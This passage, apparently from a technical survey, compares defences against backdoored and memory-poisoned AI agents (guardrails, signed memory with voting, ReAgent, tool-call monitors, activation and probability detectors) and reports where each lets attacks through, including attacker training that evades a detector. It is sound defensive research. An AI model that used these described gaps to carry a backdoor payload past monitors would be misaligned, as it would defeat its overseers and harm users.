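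### Guardrails on observations and actions

Boisvert and colleagues placed two guardrail models between their backdoored agents and the environment. They configured LlamaFirewall to detect injected prompts, insecure code and hidden characters, and Granite Guardian to detect jailbreaks, harm and unethical behaviour. Each guardrail read the observation and the agent's next action, and an alarm ended the task. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the most heavily poisoned agents and for those trained through environment poisoning.

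| Agent | Trigger in the observation | No guardrail | LlamaFirewall | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Privacy notice | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web | Text about accessibility | 100% | 93.9% | 95.2% |
| Customer service | Injected instruction | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web | Injected instruction | 91.7% | 84.6% | 92.7% |

As in data screening, the first two triggers contained little that the guardrails could detect. LlamaFirewall lowered the ASR for injected instructions by only 7 points on the web and not at all in customer service, even though it includes a detector for such text.

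LlamaFirewall did best with a 3-billion-parameter agent on airline tasks, where the ASR fell from 55% to 37%. For the 7-billion-parameter agent on the same tasks, the ASR was 98% without LlamaFirewall and 99% with it. The guardrail rarely raised false alarms (3.3% or less in every customer-service test), so its weakness was missed attacks.

These guardrails look for text or actions that are harmful in themselves. *AgentRAE*, whose triggers are notifications on a phone's screen, discusses a monitor that instead flags unusual sequences of actions. It predicts that such a monitor would work poorly unless it can account for what the user wants, because phone agents routinely open apps. A specialised detector can do better on the text it was trained to find. One trained by Fernandez Arias and colleagues caught nearly every successful attack with familiar planted text, but almost none with an unfamiliar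 set of tools.

### Checks on retrieved records

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups defences against memory poisoning by when they act: before the agent stores a record, after it retrieves one, or just before the record affects a decision. Later checks have an advantage because they can use information about the current task. For example, a rule about copying the end-of-month report to an outsider may look harmless when the agent stores it, but much less so when the agent is about to send the report.

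*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a screen that runs after retrieval. A language model compares each retrieved record with the user's current request. The model drops records that are not directly relevant, records that give instructions (unless the source is trusted), and unverifiable claims from untrusted outside sources.

A record planted by MINJA might pass all three tests. It concerns the patient the user asked about, contains no command, and comes from the agent's own past work. The screen also judges records one at a time, so it could miss harm that Gao and colleagues found arises only when an agent retrieves several records together. Apparent trustworthiness is also a poor guide, because an attacker can disguise a record's source. In tests reported in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, even a defence that traced each record's history failed in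 47% of such cases.

*SMSR* (2026) protects memory without judging the text. It adds a cryptographic signature to each record that enters memory through an approved route and rejects unsigned records. The agent then answers several times, each time with a different random part of its memory left out, and SMSR uses the majority answer. If only a few records are poisoned, most runs should be free of them.

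Signatures blocked every unsigned record in the tests. They can't stop an attack in which the agent itself writes the false record, because that record arrives by an approved route. Voting is meant for such cases. In 150 trials of one such attack, the full system cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 65.3% to 5.3%. With voting alone, the ASR was 8.0% when the memory held 20 ordinary records, but 37.8% in the main test store.

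Voting suits questions with a short answer. An agent can't buy a product five times and then pick the most common purchase, so it would have to vote on each action before taking it. Voting also doesn't protect against a reliable backdoor in the weights, since every run contains the same trigger and backdoor and would produce the same payload.

### Comparing thoughts, actions and requests

Li and colleagues built ReAgent, a three-step defence based on the idea that a triggered agent contradicts itself or its user.

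1. After each thought and action, a language model judges whether the action matches the thought. A thought about finding a file followed by a command that deletes files is a mismatch.
2. When the task is finished, the model reads only the agent's thoughts and writes down the request they seem to be answering.
3. The model compares this reconstructed request with the real one. If the reconstruction contains a goal the user never mentioned, it raises an alarm.

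In the notation used for traces, the two comparisons are:

```
at each step:     alarm if a_i does not match t_i
after the run:    q′ = M(t_1, …, t_n);  alarm if q′ does not match q
```

`M` is the agent's own language model, so the defender doesn't need a second one. The design makes the payload hard to hide. If the payload appears only in the actions, they no longer match the thoughts, and if it appears in the thoughts as well, it should also appear in the reconstructed request.

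The researchers tested both kinds of backdoor on agents based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with half the training data poisoned. They compared ReAgent with rephrasing and with SelfCheckGPT, which generates several responses and checks whether they agree. Each range in the table covers the three models.

| Task | Payload appears in | ASR with rephrasing | ASR with SelfCheckGPT | ASR with ReAgent | ReAgent's false alarms |
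|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Thoughts and actions | 46–58% | 52–67% | 24–30% | 4–5% |
| Operating system | Actions only | 80–90% | 78–84% | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Database | Thoughts and actions | 97–99% | 89–94% | 4–10% | 6–8% |
| Database | Actions only | 97–99% | 88–94% | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Shopping | Thoughts and actions | 84–97% | 88–94% | 12–37% | 16–24% |
| Shopping | Actions only | 89–98% | 82–90% | 10–48% | 12–22% |

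ReAgent did much better than the alternatives on every task, but the low ASRs for the first backdoor in the table probably overstate ReAgent's effect. Rephrasing and SelfCheckGPT also had their lowest ASRs against that backdoor, which suggests that it fired less reliably even without a defense. These results include no undefended agent for comparison.

Comparing requests was better at catching backdoors that appeared in the thoughts, and comparing thoughts with actions was better at catching the others. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, attack success rates were about equally low under both comparisons. Li and colleagues suggest that this model may be good enough to reconstruct, from a single step, a request that contains the malicious action.

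Results depend heavily on the quality of the judge. In one test, prompting the judge to explain its verdicts cut the ASR from 14% to 10% and false alarms from 38% to 6%. Standard text-similarity measures worked poorly because the real and reconstructed requests often differ by a single word, such as "Adidas". With GPT-4o on operating-system tasks, the ASR was 12% and the false alarm rate was 6%. SelfCheckGPT also did better with GPT-4o, with its ASR falling to 23%.

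ReAgent compares requests only after the task is complete, when the database agent has already deleted the rows, so an ASR of 4% doesn't mean that it prevented 96% of the damage. To prevent the harm, a defender would have to run the agent on a copy of the database first, or repeat the comparison before every irreversible action. The check on each thought and action can prevent the harm if it runs before the tool call.

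Li and colleagues acknowledge that ReAgent has difficulty detecting an attack when the payload fits the request. If a user asks for sneakers and the agent buys Adidas sneakers, the purchase satisfies the request, and the harm is that the agent ignored other options. ReAgent still caught many of these purchases, apparently because the agent's thoughts mentioned a brand that the user hadn't. But a shopping agent without a backdoor also has to choose a brand, and the false alarm rate was highest in this task. The researchers trace some false alarms to differences in wording, such as "within my price range" instead of "below $40".

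All of the triggers were in the request. In principle, neither comparison depends on the trigger's location, because both check for the payload's effects. Triggers in observations could still be harder to detect. A web page often gives an agent a good reason to change its plan, such as a sold-out product, and the reconstructed request may then differ from the real one even without an attack. If the trigger is a brand in the search results, the agent can write that an Adidas shoe looks suitable and then buy it, so that its thought matches both the action and the request.

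ReAgent also relies on the agent to judge itself. An attacker who trains the model could include examples in which it approves its own malicious actions, and Li and colleagues did not test this. Using another model as the judge would avoid the problem. In PeerGuard, a defence described by Reese and colleagues, several agents check one another's reasoning for answers that don't follow from it. This helps only if the agents don't all share the same backdoored model.

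### Tool calls and patterns of behaviour

A tool-call monitor can work without detecting the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues, whose monitor caught the leaks from their date-triggered agents, point out that a monitor has to check an agent's actions because the agent's reply doesn't prove what it did. The same reasoning applies to triggers in web pages or memory, since the malicious call still has to pass through the monitor.

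Another approach is to examine a run as a whole. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, computed 51 measures of each run's timing, the order of its actions, the tools it used and the amount of data that passed through them. The 1,198 runs came from six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half of the runs were normal and half contained a simulated attack.

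| Training of the detector | Accuracy on the same model | Accuracy on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Runs from one model | 92.7% | 49.2% |
| Runs from all six models | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Runs from all six models, with the model's name as an extra measure | 90.6% | 90.6% |

A detector trained on one model did no better than chance on another. Sanna recommends including the model's name, but nearly all of the improvement came from training on all six models. A company that adopts a new model would still need examples of normal and attacked runs from it.

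Sanna attributes the failure mainly to timing, which varied greatly between models. Since each model ran on its provider's servers, some of this variation may have come from the hardware or network. If so, moving an unchanged model to another server could cause the detector to make errors.

None of these attacks changed a model's weights. In some, the researcher added three to five malicious examples to the agent's instructions, and words such as "confidential" in the request triggered data theft. In others, the tools were compromised. The high accuracy is surprising because even the most useful measure for each model differed by only 0.18 to 0.33 standard deviations between normal and attacked runs. With only 40 test runs per model, the result needs confirmation. A backdoor that adds one short tool call to a long run might barely change any of the 51 measures.

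### Internal activations

At each layer, a language model turns its input into lists of numbers called hidden states or activations. A defender who runs the model can compare these hidden states with those from normal inputs, even if the model's output looks harmless.

Yang and colleagues tried this in 2024 with DAN, a defence designed for text classifiers. DAN measures how far a hidden state is from the usual range:

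```
distance(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )
```

Here `h` is the hidden state for one of the agent's thoughts, and `μ` and `Σ` are the mean and covariance of hidden states from clean data. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where clean data varies little. The researchers took `h` from either the last token of a thought or the average of all its tokens.

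An agent produces a thought in every round, while a classifier produces only one output, so Yang and colleagues tested two settings. In the unknown-round setting, the defender doesn't know when the trigger appears and has to examine every thought. In the known-round setting, the defender knows the round and examines only the thought that follows the trigger.

They report two measures. The first, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned sample gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The second is the share of poisoned samples the defence misses when its threshold is set to flag 5% of clean samples.

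| Trigger location | Round | AUROC | Poisoned samples missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Unknown | 74% | 95–96% |
| Request | Known | 81–82% | 83–91% |
| Observation | Unknown | 62–65% | 100% |
| Observation | Known | 68–69% | 100% |

DAN's signal was nearly useless in practice by the other measure, although the AUROCs suggest it was weak but useful. Flagging 5% of samples at random would miss 95% of the poisoned ones. DAN did no better than random flagging on request triggers in the unknown-round setting. It did worse than random on observation triggers in both settings, because the most unusual thoughts all came from clean runs.

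Yang and colleagues call the known-round setting impractical, since a defender who knew when the trigger appeared would hardly need a detector. The setting is more realistic for request triggers. The sneakers backdoor, for example, always changes the first thought, so a defender could check the first thought of every run. When the trigger is in a search result, the round varies. Knowing the round didn't help detection much, which Yang and colleagues suggest is because the payload is a short phrase in a long thought. They expect their Thought-Attack, which leaves the final answer correct, to be even harder to detect.

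Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, obtained much better results on chat models. Their detector looks at how the hidden state changes from one layer to the next:

```
δ_l = h_(l+1) − h_l
s_l = ‖ (δ_l − μ_l) / σ_l ‖
```

`h_l` is the hidden state at layer `l` for the last token of the input, and `μ_l` and `σ_l` are the usual mean and spread of the change `δ_l`. A high `s_l` means the layer changed the hidden state in an unusual way. The method combines the scores from all layers into one, accounting for correlations between layers. If the combined score is too high, the system returns a safe fallback message instead of an answer. The detector needs 200 clean examples and no knowledge of the trigger.

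The tests covered four models, seven kinds of trigger and two payloads (negative sentiment and refusal to answer). The average attack success rate fell to between 0.7% and 4.2%, depending on the model, with false alarm rates of 12.5–15.7%. Min and colleagues left two of the 56 combinations out of these averages because those models also misbehaved on clean inputs. In those two combinations, the detector missed about 77% of attacks. Including them raises the two affected averages from 4.2% to 9.4% and from 1.3% to 6.8%.

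They also let an attacker train against the detector. With moderate effort, the attacker gained nothing, but at the strongest setting, 76.5% of attacks with one kind of trigger got past the detector, compared with 16.5% and 4.0% for two others.

None of the backdoor tests involved an agent. The nearest evidence for observation triggers comes from tests on prompt injections in emails and in material for coding questions. The detector flagged every injection written as ordinary text, but as few as 43% of malicious code snippets in the coding tasks. It also needed clean examples from the same kind of task. An agent's input changes at each step as the trace grows, so 200 clean first steps might be of little use for judging what is normal at step 15.

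The detector reads the hidden states once, just before the model writes its first output token. In an agent, it could do this at the start of every step, after each new observation arrives. That check would come too early to catch a trigger that first appears in the agent's own thought during the step, so it could not prevent a payload action in the same step.

Other activation checks look for a specific property instead of anything unusual. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses a probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states, to detect that a tool-using agent has been exposed to an injected instruction. When the probe detects exposure, the method adds text to the start of the agent's reasoning to help models that recognise a risk but still make the unsafe tool call. Typical backdoor triggers, such as a brand name or a privacy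 notice, contain no instruction, so this kind of probe may not detect them.

Running a probe on a live agent also requires suitable software, such as *Undercurrent* (2026), which lets defenders attach their own probes. It distinguishes inline probes, which can stop the model as it writes, from asynchronous probes, which only observe. For a backdoor with a delay of 1, an asynchronous probe may raise its alarm after the harmful call has run. An inline probe can prevent the call, but the defender has to decide whether the agent continues unchecked or stops if the probe itself fails.

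### Token probabilities

The CleanGen defence compares the probabilities that the suspect model and a clean reference model give each word. A much higher probability from the suspect model may be due to a backdoor. In the chat-model tests by Min and colleagues, CleanGen reduced the average ASR to 1.3% on Llama 3, 3.7% on Qwen2.5 7B and 12.3% on Gemma 2.

Feng and colleagues applied the same idea to the agents in their BackdoorAgent benchmark. On average, words that served the attacker had slightly higher probabilities than other words, but the difference varied between tasks. Detection was only modestly better than chance. They suggest that the steps between trigger and payload and the surrounding retrieved documents and tool results dilute the signal.

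At least part of the result has a simpler explanation. When an attack in the benchmark leaves the model's weights clean, a reference model that reads the same malicious text may be just as likely to follow it, so the two models would assign similar probabilities. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against using CleanGen on an agent whose weights contain a backdoor. Feng and colleagues also combined the results for all attack types, so trigger locations cannot be compared.

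### Matching checks to trigger locations

The next table combines these results with the memory experiments above. "Tested" means someone has measured the check on a backdoor of that kind. "Reasoned" means the verdict follows from what the check reads, and "unknown" means neither testing nor reasoning gives a clear answer. The first three columns of verdicts assume the association is in the model's weights or prompt. The last column covers poisoned memory, whose trigger may be in the request or in an observation.

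| Check | Trigger in the request or system message | Trigger in an observation | Trigger in the agent's reasoning | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | Tested: finds "cf" but not ordinary words | Reasoned: no | Reasoned: no | Reasoned: only if the request contains a rare string |
| Rephrasing | Tested: mostly fails | Reasoned: no | Reasoned: no | Tested: stops AgentPoison but not MemPoison |
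| Guardrail models | Unknown | Tested: mostly fail | Unknown | Tested: small effect on MemVenom |
| Signed records and voting | Reasoned: no | Reasoned: no | Reasoned: no | Tested: large effect |
| ReAgent | Tested: works, but often after the harm | Reasoned: sometimes | Reasoned: sometimes | Unknown |
| Tool-call monitor | Tested: caught every leak of one kind | Reasoned: yes | Reasoned: yes | Reasoned: yes |
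| Behaviour patterns | Tested: works on simulated attacks and familiar models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| DAN | Tested: mostly fails | Tested: fails | Unknown | Unknown |
| Changes between layers | Tested on chat models: works, with many false alarms | Unknown | Reasoned: too late for the same step | Unknown |
| Token probabilities | Tested: weak | Tested: weak | Unknown | Tested: weak |

In the table, no check is marked as tested on reasoning triggers. Nearly all the encouraging results are for triggers in the request or system message, and the checks tested on observation triggers did badly.

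A tool-call monitor is the best starting point for a defender who doesn't know where the trigger is, because the payload usually has to become a tool call. The monitor needs access to the user's request, since many malicious calls look normal on their own. It would still miss a biased purchase or the use of a particular translation tool, because the request seems to justify those calls. The defender has to compare many runs to detect them.

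### False alarms

A check that runs at every step has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags a share `f` of normal steps, and its errors at different steps are independent, then over `n` steps:

```
P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − f)^n
```

With a false alarm rate of 5% per step, a normal run of 20 steps has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one false alarm. To keep the chance for the whole run at 5%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.26%. If the detector that Min and colleagues tested kept its false alarm rate of 12.5–15.7% at every step, it would interrupt 93–97% of such runs.

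Errors are rarely independent in practice. A check that reacts to something in the request may flag every step of one run and none of another, so the actual chance of a false alarm during a run may be well below 64%. The extra steps don't offset the false alarms by catching more attacks, since a payload may appear in only one step.

Rare triggers cause a separate problem, even for a check that gives one verdict per run. If `r` is the share of runs in which the backdoor fires, then:

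```
share of alarms that are real = r × c / ( r × c + (1 − r) × f )
```

Here `c` is the share of attacks the check catches, and `f` is now the share of normal runs it wrongly flags. For the GPT-3.5 database agent, ReAgent caught 96% of attacks and wrongly flagged 8% of normal runs, which are realistic values for `c` and `f`. If the backdoor fires in one run in 10,000, a check with these rates would raise about one true alarm and 800 false ones in 10,000 runs. For half of the alarms to be real, the check could wrongly flag only about one normal run in 10,000.

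Test results can hide this problem because tests often include as many attacks as normal runs. In Sanna's balanced test, about 93% of the alarms were correct. For a company with 10,000 runs a day, 100 of them backdoored, Sanna estimates that the detector would catch about 93 of the backdoored runs and wrongly flag about 703 normal ones, so only 12% of its alarms would be correct.

False alarms are less of a problem when the trigger is made of ordinary words. If 2% of requests mentioned sneakers and set off a backdoor, the check with a 96% detection rate and an 8% false alarm rate would raise about one real alarm for every four false ones. An analyst could then look for what the flagged runs have in common. With a rare trigger, a second, more careful check has to remove most of the false alarms before anyone reads them. The two-stage monitor for date-triggered leaks works this way, but even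 its false alarm rate of 1.73% per call would give a 29% chance of at least one false alarm in a run with 20 independent calls.
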